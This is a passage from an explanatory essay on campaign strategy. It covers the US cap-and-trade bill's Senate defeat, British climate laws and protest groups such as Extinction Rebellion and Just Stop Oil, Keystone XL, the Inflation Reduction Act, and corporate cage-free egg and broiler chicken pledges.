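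The arrangement helped assemble a majority in committee but was hard to explain to voters. In May 2009 only 24% of people in a national poll said they understood what cap and trade meant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the bill would cost the average household about $140 a year in 2020. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families it could cost them up to $3,100.

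### From the House to the Senate

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, so it needed the eight Republicans who voted in favour.

That summer, supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings about the climate bill and health reform. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a Senate seat in Massachusetts with Tea Party support. McCain had sponsored carbon caps in 2003 and 2005, but abandoned the cause as he faced a primary challenge from the right. In April an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to trade concessions for the votes of oil-state senators.

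Senators John Kerry and Joseph Lieberman proposed their own version in May 2010. In *A closer look at the Kerry-Lieberman cap-and-trade proposal* (Grist, 2010), Stavins found that their bill divided the permits' value much as the House bill had, with 18% for industry. No Republican senator would support any version, and in July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

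Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, blames the failure on USCAP's strategy and on a change in the Republican Party that USCAP's leaders missed. She cites League of Conservation Voters scores, which rate members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters shifted later, and their doubts about climate change rose sharply after 2006, as Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax. By 2009 a Republican senator who made a deal risked losing the next primary, even if business leaders wanted the deal.

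Skocpol also argues that the climate campaign had no organised base outside Washington to push back. One supporting campaign spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate, but the advertisements seldom explained how the bill would help an ordinary family.

She compares this with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups that spent $47 million over two years and organised across the country. HCAN wanted a public insurance plan. When that demand failed, it kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the health bill, which became law in March 2010. The climate movement had no equivalent group to press wavering senators that spring.

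The comparison is suggestive, but the two bills were in different positions. The Senate passed a health bill on Christmas Eve 2009, before Brown's victory, with 60 votes from Democrats and their allies, and afterward Democrats needed only a simple majority to approve the final changes. The climate bill had never passed the Senate, and some Democrats were certain to oppose it. Senate insiders interviewed by Skocpol and a colleague also dismissed HCAN's contribution, though they had a motive to credit themselves.

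Environmentalists in Washington often blamed the recession for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol replies that the House passed the bill during the recession and that Congress also enacted health reform. Public concern about climate change had also begun to fall in 2007, before the economy shrank. Robert Brulle and two other sociologists tracked that concern quarterly from 2002 and found that the economy had a modest effect, while politicians' statements and votes had the largest. The recession is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, but high unemployment probably still made it harder to sell a bill that raised energy prices.

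Others blamed President Obama for putting health reform first and not fighting hard enough in the Senate. Skocpol heard nearly identical complaints about Obama from health reformers, whose bill passed. The White House helped find the last votes for the climate bill in the House, and a Markey aide said it would have failed there without that help. But in the Senate, the missing votes were Republican. When climate advocates asked for more help, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans".

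The filibuster is a better explanation. Under Senate rules, 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. A 2008 climate bill got 48 votes to 36, and its supporters said that six absent senators would also have backed it, so it might have had a simple majority. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote requirement and the split among Democrats make the failure unsurprising, but she asks why USCAP expected Republicans to supply the missing votes.

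Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agrees that the Republican shift was the underlying problem, but adds that many politicians and journalists also failed to anticipate it. If so, the case for Skocpol's remedy, a grassroots network, is weaker. Such a network might have kept more Democrats united, but it probably could not have protected Republican senators from their own primary voters in 2010.

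### Mandates and fallbacks

Neither Myers nor USCAP's environmental members could commit the rest of their movement to a deal. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org thought USCAP had conceded too much to polluters. Companies that made concessions to the negotiators therefore had no assurance that other campaigners would stop asking for more.

HCAN was better prepared to compromise because its member groups had agreed on detailed principles and contributed staff and money before the fight began. But it treated insurance companies as enemies and did not have to bargain with them. A tobacco negotiator who sought the same kind of advance agreement might never have got it, since Glantz's allies were unlikely to approve any limit on lawsuits.

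The companies in USCAP kept more freedom than their environmental partners. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council could not campaign for stricter terms without breaking the agreement. Both groups repeatedly made concessions on free permits and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, for example by protecting a rainforest.

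After each deal failed, the movement's position depended on what still threatened the industry. The tobacco companies still faced the states' lawsuits when the McCain bill failed, so they resumed negotiations and settled within five months. Climate campaigners had a weaker fallback, the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Senate negotiators had been willing to trade that power for votes, which angered the Sierra Club and other groups. The agency kept it because the bill failed, and after the November 2010 elections House Republicans tried to take it away.

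## Mass climate protest and the laws that followed

Britain passed a legally binding limit on its carbon emissions in 2008, two years before the American cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate. The environmental group Friends of the Earth had proposed the law and spent three years campaigning for it, mostly by getting voters to lobby their members of Parliament (MPs). Mass disruptive protest over climate change came a decade later. Britain and the United States passed major climate laws soon afterward, but it is much harder to show that the protests caused them.

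### The Big Ask

Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, noticed in 2004 that British emissions had stopped falling, although the government had a target for 2010. She also thought the target was badly designed. The climate responds to the total carbon released over time, but a government with a target for a single year could take any path to it and then let emissions rise again. She and a colleague, Martyn Williams, came up with a law that would make emissions fall every year. The group chose a rate of at least 3%, which compounds to a cut of about 75% over 45 years.

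Carter and Childs describe the campaign, called the Big Ask, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. Childs helped to run it, so their account may be generous, but they draw on interviews with officials and politicians. The campaigners deliberately did not say how the country should cut its emissions. They avoided opposing nuclear power, for example, because doing so could have lost them supporters in Parliament.

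The campaign's supporters sent postcards to individual MPs, and the organisers found that about 200 cards were usually enough to persuade an MP to sign a motion calling for the law. Local groups therefore spread their efforts across constituencies. By November 2006 about 130,000 people had contacted their MP, and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed, including a majority in every party.

Competition between politicians made this pressure more effective. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to soften his party's image. Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, hoped to be the next prime minister and could not ignore the challenge. That same month he invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilise the public, because outside pressure would make it easier for the government to act.

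On 1 September 2006 Cameron appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. The environment secretary, David Miliband, had doubted that a new law was the right option, but he now said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate. He also recruited Worthington to help draft the bill.

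The final Climate Change Act required an 80% cut by 2050, up from 60% in the first draft, and set a limit on emissions for each five-year period. Friends of the Earth had wanted binding annual targets instead, but Worthington, by then inside the government, thought the group's focus on them was a distraction. The Act also created an independent Committee on Climate Change to advise on targets, an idea Cameron had added to his own version of the bill. MPs passed the Act by 463 votes to three.

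Other events also helped, including the Stern report on the economic cost of climate change and the contest to succeed Tony Blair as prime minister. The government would probably have acted on climate change without the Big Ask. But Miliband was considering personal carbon allowances, and his predecessor had rejected a new law outright, so there is a strong case that the campaign determined which action the government took.

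Attempts to copy the Big Ask show how much it depended on circumstances. From 2008, Friends of the Earth groups in seven European countries lobbied for similar laws, just as the financial crisis was drawing political attention away from climate change. Postcards to individual MPs also work less well where people vote for a party list and have no local representative. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups backed a draft law, but the government withdrew it shortly before the 2010 election. Several European countries did pass climate laws later, though Carter and Childs do not try to establish whether the campaigns contributed.

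The agreement between the British parties did not last either. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they won the next election, according to *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025).

### Extinction Rebellion and the net-zero law

In April 2019 protesters from Extinction Rebellion blocked five major road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. The group wanted the government to "tell the truth" about climate change, to cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and to let a citizens' assembly, chosen at random like a jury, guide its policy. Less than two months later the prime minister, Theresa May, announced a legal target of net zero by 2050.

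The protests look less decisive when set beside the work that was already under way. Evans (2018), in *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*, traces the early steps:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Energy minister says Britain will need a net-zero law |
| April 2018 | Government announces that it will ask the Committee on Climate Change about its long-term targets |
| 8 October 2018 | UN climate panel reports on the effects of 1.5°C of warming |
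| 15 October 2018 | Government formally asks the committee when Britain should reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion holds its first big protest |
| April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion blocks roads in London |
| 2 May 2019 | Committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | May announces the target |

In *CCC to advise Government on UK’s long-term emissions targets* (2018), the Committee on Climate Change had promised its advice within six months, so it would have reported in the spring of 2019 even without the road blockades. The committee also proposed the target year, which was 25 years later than the one Extinction Rebellion demanded.

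However, the government did not have to act on the advice so quickly. Evans reports that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had resisted even the announcement of April 2018. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, credits the protesters with raising interest in climate change. But in *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate*, she also describes May as a departing prime minister looking for a legacy, on an issue where the parties already agreed. The Treasury obtained a review of the target, to be held after five years, in case other countries did not follow. Utility Week reports that the House of Commons approved the target without a vote after a 90-minute debate. The protests may well have helped May overrule the Treasury, but she had other reasons to do so.

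Extinction Rebellion did not treat the law as a victory. At a meeting on 26 June, its members told two ministers that the 2050 target was "wholly inadequate", according to Extinction Rebellion (2019). A week earlier one of its founders, Gail Bradbrook, had appeared before a parliamentary committee beside Worthington, by then a member of the House of Lords. In the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), Bradbrook calls the target a testament to radical campaigning but also "dishonest, half-baked". Worthington made narrower criticisms. She said the government had left out international flights and shipping, and could still meet the target by paying for emissions cuts abroad. A minister could have fixed both problems with an amendment.

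There is better evidence that the protests affected public opinion. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 832 people before the blockades and as many of them as possible during and after, and found that concern about the environment rose. In a separate experiment with 1,441 people, a BBC report and a video by Extinction Rebellion increased support for activism, while an article from the *Daily Mail*, a right-wing newspaper, reduced it. Kenward belonged to Extinction Rebellion, which also collected the data, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and Brick was independent of the group.

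A second study used a general household survey that happened to be under way at the time. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022) reports that people interviewed after the protests were less likely to oppose green policies and behaviour. But they were less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly products, and no more likely to think an environmental crisis was imminent.

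### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil began protesting in 2022 with a much smaller demand than Extinction Rebellion's. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its first plan was to disrupt the fuel supply directly. One organiser interviewed for Waging Nonviolence's *The method behind Just Stop Oil’s madness* recalled the reasoning that, because twelve terminals handled 80% of Britain's petrol, 3,000 people could force ministers to respond by holding the terminals for three weeks.

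Activists blocked terminals that April, but ministers made no concessions and few newspapers covered the protests. Courts then issued injunctions that raised the penalties for returning. In October two members threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and the group was in the news for months. It turned to motorways, sports events and museums, giving up leverage over the oil supply for publicity. A survey taken around its motorway blockade that November found a possible benefit to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab had also commissioned three surveys around the terminal protests, which found no loss of support for climate policies.

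The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a promise to issue no new licences. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil declared that it had won and would hold its last street protest in April. It claimed to have kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground. Hames (2025), in *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*, reported that other campaigners said the victory did not belong to Just Stop Oil alone, and that some thought its behaviour had made it politically harder for the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, to act. Just Stop Oil also claimed that courts had ruled new licences unlawful, when in fact a Scottish court had overturned the approvals for two fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, after Greenpeace and the campaign group Uplift sued.

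A ban on new licences does not stop companies from developing fields they have already licensed. In October 2026 the government, now led by Andy Burnham, approved Jackdaw again and was still considering Rosebank (Hui, 2026, *What to know about the debate around oil and gas drilling*). Two weeks later it announced a bill that would make the ban on new exploration licences permanent (Mishra, 2026, *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*) but support continued production in existing areas (Enerdata, 2026, *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas*). Granting Just Stop Oil's demand changed less than the group claimed, partly because it had chosen a demand that a government could easily grant.

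Its members faced new laws and long prison sentences. A law passed in 2022 set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance, and another in 2023 made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or people in a way that could cause serious disruption. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for planning the motorway blockade, and four others to four years each. An appeal court later reduced all five sentences. *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) describes a report that counted 286 cases since 2019 in which courts had jailed climate or pro-Palestinian protesters. One of the report's publishers, Defend Our Juries, campaigns on the protesters' behalf.

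Prosecutions continued after the protests stopped. In September 2026 two supporters received suspended sentences for spraying paint on an Oxford library almost three years earlier (Just Stop Oil (2026)).

Members told Hames that recruitment became harder once prison was a real prospect. Shut the System, a group that cut internet cables at insurers' offices, said harsh penalties were pushing protest underground. The sociologist Dana Fisher told Grist that repression comes when activism is "starting to resonate and work". She may sometimes be right, but governments can also punish a group because it is unpopular and voters will not object, so prison sentences are poor evidence that a protest succeeded.

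### Keystone XL

After the climate bill failed in 2010, American campaigners targeted Keystone XL, a planned pipeline that would carry up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. They chose it because the decision did not depend on the Senate. The pipeline would cross the border, so it needed a permit from the president.

In the late summer of 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people during two weeks of sit-ins outside the White House. Thousands of protesters encircled the building that November, and a few days later the State Department postponed its decision to study other routes. Nebraska's ranchers and its Republican governor had also objected to the route, which ran over an important source of groundwater. Their opposition gave President Obama a reason to delay that was unrelated to climate change.

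Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015. President Trump approved it in 2017, but lawsuits held up construction until President Biden cancelled the permit on his first day in office in 2021. The company then abandoned the project. As with nuclear reactors, delay helped opponents by keeping the project unfinished until a sympathetic official could stop it.

The effect on emissions is much less certain. The State Department concluded in a 2014 review that the pipeline would probably make little difference to how much oil Canada produced, since trains and other pipelines could carry it. But it acknowledged that the higher cost of rail could reduce production if oil prices stayed low. Prices fell sharply later that year, but Canadian production kept growing without the pipeline, so the campaign's main achievement may have been to show activists that they could win.

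### Sunrise, Manchin and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, became famous on 13 November 2018. A week after the Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, about 200 Sunrise members occupied the office of the Democrats' House leader, Nancy Pelosi. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a seat in Congress, joined them. The protesters wanted a committee to draft a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs.

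Pelosi set up a climate committee but gave it no power to write laws. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, who had co-sponsored the 2009 climate bill, introduced a Green New Deal resolution. It did not pass. When Republicans forced a vote in the Senate, 57 senators voted against taking it up, most Democrats abstained, and nobody voted in favour.

Sunrise had more success inside the Democratic Party. It supported Bernie Sanders in the 2020 presidential primaries and gave Joe Biden's climate plan an F. After Biden won the primaries, he and Sanders set up joint policy groups, and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, joined the one on climate. In July Biden announced a larger plan, with $2 trillion of spending over four years and a goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035. This is the best evidence of the movement's influence, although Biden also needed Sanders's voters and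 wanted to revive the economy during the pandemic.

The Democrats then won exactly half the seats in the Senate. They could pass a budget bill with the vice president's casting vote, avoiding the filibuster that had blocked earlier climate bills. But because a budget bill must deal with taxes and spending, this route favoured subsidies over limits on emissions. It also required the vote of every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state.

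Manchin rejected a plan to reward utilities for adding clean power and fine those that did not, and in December 2021 he rejected the whole package. Activists surrounded his houseboat in kayaks and blocked his car. They had little leverage over him, since Trump had won West Virginia by almost 39 percentage points.

The final deal came from private talks. Manchin withdrew again in mid-July 2022, citing inflation, but within days he was negotiating in secret with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Other senators and the economist Lawrence Summers reassured him that the bill would not make inflation worse. On 25 July police arrested six congressional staff members at a climate sit-in in Schumer's office, and two days later Schumer and Manchin announced an agreement. The talks had resumed a week before the sit-in, so the sit-in did not prompt them.

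The Inflation Reduction Act became law in August 2022 with about $369 billion for energy and climate over ten years. In return for his support, Manchin got guaranteed sales of oil and gas leases and a promise of help for a gas pipeline in his state. Protest had helped make climate change a priority for Democrats, while a few insiders decided what went into the law. Amenta and colleagues found the same division of influence in earlier movements.

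### Whether the subsidies created defenders

The law's supporters expected its subsidies to lead companies to build factories, many of them in Republican districts. Workers and local politicians would then resist repeal. Most of the announced investment did go to Republican districts, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy tax credits.

Almost all of them nevertheless voted for the tax and spending law that cut the credits back that July:

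| Subsidy | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Household solar panels and insulation | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries | Kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Carbon capture | Kept |

The defenders had some effect. Republican senators won the extra year for wind and solar projects to begin construction, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on those projects. But the letter's signers were unwilling to defeat their president's main bill over the credits. A member of Congress who broke with Trump risked a primary challenge, much as a Republican who supported carbon limits had in 2010.

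Nuclear power and carbon capture had Republican supporters long before 2022, so the survival of their credits does not prove that the strategy partly worked. The law's designers can reasonably reply that it had less than three years to build a constituency. Many factories were still unfinished and had yet to hire the workers who might have lobbied for it. Even so, a subsidy that needs ten years to build support is risky when control of Congress can change every two years.

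### What 50 studies found

Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, reviewed 50 studies and sorted their findings by the strength of the evidence. Thomas-Walters is also an activist with Extinction Rebellion. The examples below come from a summary for campaigners by the Commons Social Change Library:

| Evidence | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Media coverage and public opinion | Concern about climate change in Germany rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests |
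| Moderate | Votes | The German Greens gained 2 to 2.5 points in areas with Fridays for Future protests |
| Moderate | Company finances | Carbon-intensive companies lost value, often briefly |
| Suggestive | Government policy | Britain introduced an insulation scheme after the group Insulate Britain blocked roads |
| Suggestive | Emissions | American areas with more environmental activism in the 1970s had cleaner air decades later |

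The evidence for the German effect is strong, but the effect is small, at 1.2 points. The evidence is weakest on policy and emissions, which climate activists ultimately want to change. Researchers can survey thousands of people before and after a march, but a country passes few climate laws, and each has many causes.

Insulate Britain shows how uncertain the estimates are. The summary gives a 10% chance that the group's blockades brought forward a package of insulation policies by about a year, which is an average gain of roughly five weeks. Having the policies five weeks earlier across a whole country might be worth a great deal compared with the cost of a small campaign, but there is a 90% chance that the blockades did not have this effect.

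The summary also reports that about a quarter of the projects targeted by environmental protests were delayed or cancelled. Companies delay and cancel projects for many reasons, so this figure means little without the rate for similar projects that nobody opposed. Most of the 50 studies come from the United States and Western Europe, and very few checked whether the effects lasted.

### Last Generation and the backlash

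Thomas-Walters and colleagues found little evidence that disruptive protests turn people against climate policy. The large French experiment did find such an effect, so the question is still open. The British trial of news articles, most of which concerned Just Stop Oil, found the opposite. But Vandeweerdt and a collaborator note that British attitudes overall became less favourable to the environment over the same period. Any benefit from the protests was too small to reverse that trend.

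Germany allows a closer comparison because two climate groups with different tactics were active at once. Fridays for Future organised school strikes and legal marches. Members of Last Generation began gluing themselves to roads in early 2022, but the group's demands were modest, such as a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport.

Newspaper coverage of Last Generation was associated with only brief and mixed changes in support for Fridays for Future. Reactions on Twitter were more hostile. Meyer, Pröschel and Brüggemann analysed about five million German posts from January 2022 to June 2023. According to a summary in Climate Matters' *Study of the Month*, posts about Last Generation drew almost ten times as much engagement as posts about Fridays for Future. In the debate about Fridays for Future, 71% took the protesters' side, compared with 53% in the debate about Last Generation.

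Most of the hostility came from opponents of the protests. They used toxic language about twice as often when addressing supporters as when talking among themselves, and this gap was twice as large in the debate about Last Generation. Supporters showed no similar increase. Disruption therefore seems to have given right-wing users something to organise against, though people who argue about protests on Twitter are not typical voters, and many of them may already have opposed climate policy.

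Studies of public opinion also don't measure the backlash from governments. German police raided members of Last Generation in May 2023 on suspicion of forming a criminal organisation, and the group stopped gluing its members to roads in January 2024. Britain's new protest laws still apply to every other movement, including groups that never blocked a road.

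## Company pledges and ballot measures for farm animals

Climate campaigners mostly wanted governments to act. Farm animal advocates in the United States had little hope of that, because Congress has never limited how tightly farms may confine hens or pigs. They instead took their demands to food companies, which can change what they buy without a new law, and to voters in states that allow ballot measures. Their main targets were battery cages, which give each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper, and the narrow crates in which many farms keep pregnant pigs.

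### Henry Spira and Revlon

In an early campaign of this kind, Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, tried to end the Draize test, in which laboratories put cosmetics and other chemicals into rabbits' eyes to measure irritation. He targeted a single company, Revlon, because pictures of blinded rabbits could badly damage its glamorous image. He asked Revlon to spend only 0.01% of its annual sales, about $170,000, on research into other ways of testing.

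Private talks with Revlon began in 1978 and produced nothing for more than a year, while Spira built a coalition of about 400 animal groups. In April 1980 he used a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* to ask how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake", and protests at the company's offices followed. That December Revlon promised $750,000 over three years for research at Rockefeller University. Spira then approached its competitors. Avon soon contributed a similar sum, and industry money helped to found a centre for alternatives to animal testing at Johns Hopkins University in 1981. The campaign won research money and set a precedent in 1980, but Revlon continued testing on animals until 1989.

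### How a cage-free campaign works

Campaigns for cage-free eggs follow much the same plan, although the order varies:

1. Campaigners choose a company that buys eggs, such as a supermarket, hotel group or restaurant chain. It has a brand to protect, and its purchasing decisions can affect hundreds of farms.
2. They make one narrow request, that the company stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. The company can ask its suppliers for a price and work out what agreeing would cost.
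3. They ask in private, by letter and in meetings. Some companies agree at this stage.
4. If the talks stall, an investigator may take a job at a supplier's farm and film it secretly. In November 2011 the group Mercy For Animals released footage from Sparboe, an egg producer that supplied McDonald's, and McDonald's quickly dropped the supplier.
5. The campaign goes public, with petitions, advertisements and protests at the company's headquarters.
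6. The company makes a corporate pledge, a public promise with a date. In September 2015 McDonald's promised that its American and Canadian restaurants would use only cage-free eggs within ten years.
7. Campaigners take the pledge to competitors, who can no longer say that the change is impossible. Walmart made its own pledge in April 2016, and many other large grocers did so at about the same time.
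8. They track progress, publish the results and go back to public pressure against companies that fall behind.

A company has good reason to agree to a pledge when it expects the campaign against it to cost more than the change. Suppose a restaurant chain with annual sales of $2 billion uses 100 million eggs a year, and cage-free eggs cost five cents more each. Switching would cost $5 million a year, or 0.25% of sales. A few months of bad publicity could easily look more expensive. The company also knows roughly what its maximum cost will be, which makes the switch easier for an executive to approve.

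Often one organisation negotiates with companies while another attacks them. Compassion in World Farming, a British charity, works closely with food companies and gives awards to those that improve. The Humane League, an American group, also negotiates but is better known for public pressure. The pressure makes it harder for a company to refuse, and the negotiators offer it a workable policy and some praise for adopting it. But a company could go to the friendliest group and sign something vague. Groups campaigning for chickens raised for meat tried to prevent this by agreeing on a common list of standards, so that they would all ask a company for the same thing.

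Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign formed in 1999 to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, took the division of labour much further. Its open wing held protests and sit-ins, while a covert wing attacked executives and sabotaged property. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarises a study based on interviews with both sides. Many of Huntingdon's business partners cut ties and called the decision ethical, but Huntingdon's executives said the real reason was fear. The attacks also lost the campaign public support. Police then went after the open wing's organisers, who had not condemned the violence and were easier to find. As the threat receded, companies began doing business with Huntingdon again. By contrast, a food company that has rewritten its supply contracts has less reason to switch back.

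### How many hens have left cages

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates the number of cage-free hens each month from data that egg companies and others supply. USDA (2026) estimated that there were 148.8 million at the start of July, including 21.9 million organic hens. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* lists the cage-free share of the laying flock as about 48% in May 2026.

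The share depends on which hens the total includes. *Egg production showing increases for first half of 2026* (Strickland, 2026) reports 312.9 million hens laying table eggs in February, and dividing by that number gives a similar share. The 377 million layers in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) also include hens that lay eggs for hatching, so using that total would wrongly lower the share to 39%.

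Earlier estimates come from Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*, which draws on a USDA study, from Poultry Times, and from The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025):

| Date | Cage-free share of US laying hens |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 12.9% |
| End of 2021 | About 24% |
| June 2024 | 38.5% |
| February 2025 | 42.1% |
| June 2025 | 45.7% |
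| May 2026 | About 48% |

Bird flu makes the latest part of this trend harder to interpret. The number of caged hens fell to a record low of 154.9 million in June 2025, after outbreaks had killed tens of millions of birds. Farms have since restocked, and newer figures imply that somewhat more than 160 million hens are now in cages. The cage-free flock grew faster, by about 18 million hens in a year.

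State laws could also explain some of the rise. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that pledge data can't prove that campaigns caused the change, because ten states have also restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Informa Markets reports that sales bans would cover nearly 25% of the US population by 2026. If people in those states eat an average number of eggs, the bans cover roughly a quarter of the market, but almost half of hens are cage-free. Organic farms, which had cage-free hens before most of the campaigns, account for about seven percentage points of the difference. Company pledges are the most likely reason for much of the rest, though some shoppers would have bought cage-free eggs anyway.

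### Which companies kept their promises

The most quoted compliance figure, that companies have fulfilled 92% of cage-free pledges, comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups founded by The Humane League, so the campaigners are measuring their own success. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* states that the alliance's August 2025 report covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. The rate was 89% a year earlier, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*.

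The 92% figure counts companies, so a small café chain has the same weight as a large supermarket chain. If the largest buyers are the slowest, the figure overstates how many hens have benefited. The alliance also counted pledges fulfilled by July in 2025 but by April in 2024, which gave companies three more months. Betts, who announced the result, told a reader that other work had delayed the report and that the rate had already risen by April.

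The bigger limitation is that the 92% leaves out pledges due in 2025, the deadline many of the largest companies chose. The egg producers' trade group estimated that meeting all the American pledges and state laws would require about two-thirds of the country's hens to be cage-free by 2026, but only 48% are now. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that some food manufacturers have reached 100% cage-free eggs, but that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods fall short of pledges they made a decade ago.

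Companies have done least where campaigners and laws are weakest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok, lists ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels comply, but none in Greater China do. Unilever reached 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and has said it will end its global commitment. The caterer Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries.

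Campaigners have responded by pressuring companies again. In *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, The Humane League asks supporters to write to six companies it accuses of backing out, including Unilever, which the Open Wing Alliance had praised in 2025. A campaign therefore takes resources for years after the pledge, and an organisation that disbanded once it had collected the promises could not enforce them.

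### Why chicken meat is harder

In 2016, campaigners launched a similar pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment, for chickens raised for meat. Companies that sign it promise to buy chickens that have more space, natural light and things to peck at or perch on. The birds must come from slower-growing breeds, because standard breeds put on weight so fast that many have trouble walking. Slaughterhouses must stun the birds with gas before killing them.

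Companies have a much worse record on their pledges for meat chickens than on those for eggs. Compassion in World Farming compiles the European and American figures, mostly from what companies report about themselves. Foodservice Footprint reports that 410 companies in Europe had signed and that the charity assessed the 107 most influential. Of those 107, 36 had made less than 10% of the change to slower-growing breeds, including 17 that had not started. In the United States, Compassion in World Farming (2023) counted more than 230 companies with pledges, of which 52 reported some progress and two had fully complied. Most of the American pledges were due in 2024.

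German companies had promised to meet welfare standards for chickens raised for meat by 2026. *Masthuhn-Report 2026* (2026), by the animal welfare foundation Lebensmittel Fortschritt, examined 64 food companies, of which 45 had made the pledge. Their average progress was about 20%. Three companies, all restaurant or snack chains, had met every standard, and Nestlé had withdrawn. Gschweng (2026), in *Masthühner*, reports that most companies have moved their deadline to 2030. A large retailer can make such changes, as the British supermarket Waitrose did when it raised its share of chicken from slower-growing breeds from 14% to 100% in a year.

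The difference is hard to explain by production costs, which rise by a similar percentage for better chicken and cage-free eggs. A study backed by egg buyers and producers estimated in 2015 that keeping hens in cage-free barns raised the total cost of an egg by 36%. A more recent study for the European poultry industry's trade association estimated that the chicken standards added 37.5% to the cost per kilogram of meat. Animal groups cite lower figures for chicken.

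The total cost to a company differs. Eggs are a minor ingredient for a hotel or a sandwich chain, so a 36% increase hardly affects its costs, but chicken is most of what KFC sells. If a restaurant spends 2% of its sales on eggs, its costs would rise by about 0.7% of sales. If it spends 25% on chicken, they would rise by more than 9%, which is more than many restaurants earn in profit. A campaign would have to threaten far more damage to make it worthwhile for a company to pay that much.

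Companies have the most difficulty with the breed requirement. Slower-growing birds eat more feed and occupy the barn for longer, so the expense recurs with every flock. Faunalytics' *Assessing Brands’ Chicken Welfare Promises In 2023* reports that Mercy For Animals advised companies to begin with cheaper standards, such as more space and independent audits. Companies have followed that order, so many have improved barn conditions but have not yet switched to slower-growing breeds.

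Eggs also had two advantages unrelated to cost. State laws guaranteed farmers a market for cage-free eggs, which made building new barns less risky, and no state has a comparable law on chicken breeds. Shoppers can also see "cage-free" on a carton, and some will pay extra for it, but few ask which breed of chicken is in their nuggets.

### Hens per dollar

Donors have become interested in company campaigns mainly because the cost per animal seems low. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that campaigns on eggs and chicken meat between 2005 and 2018 affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. The range is wide because several of the numbers behind it are unknown.

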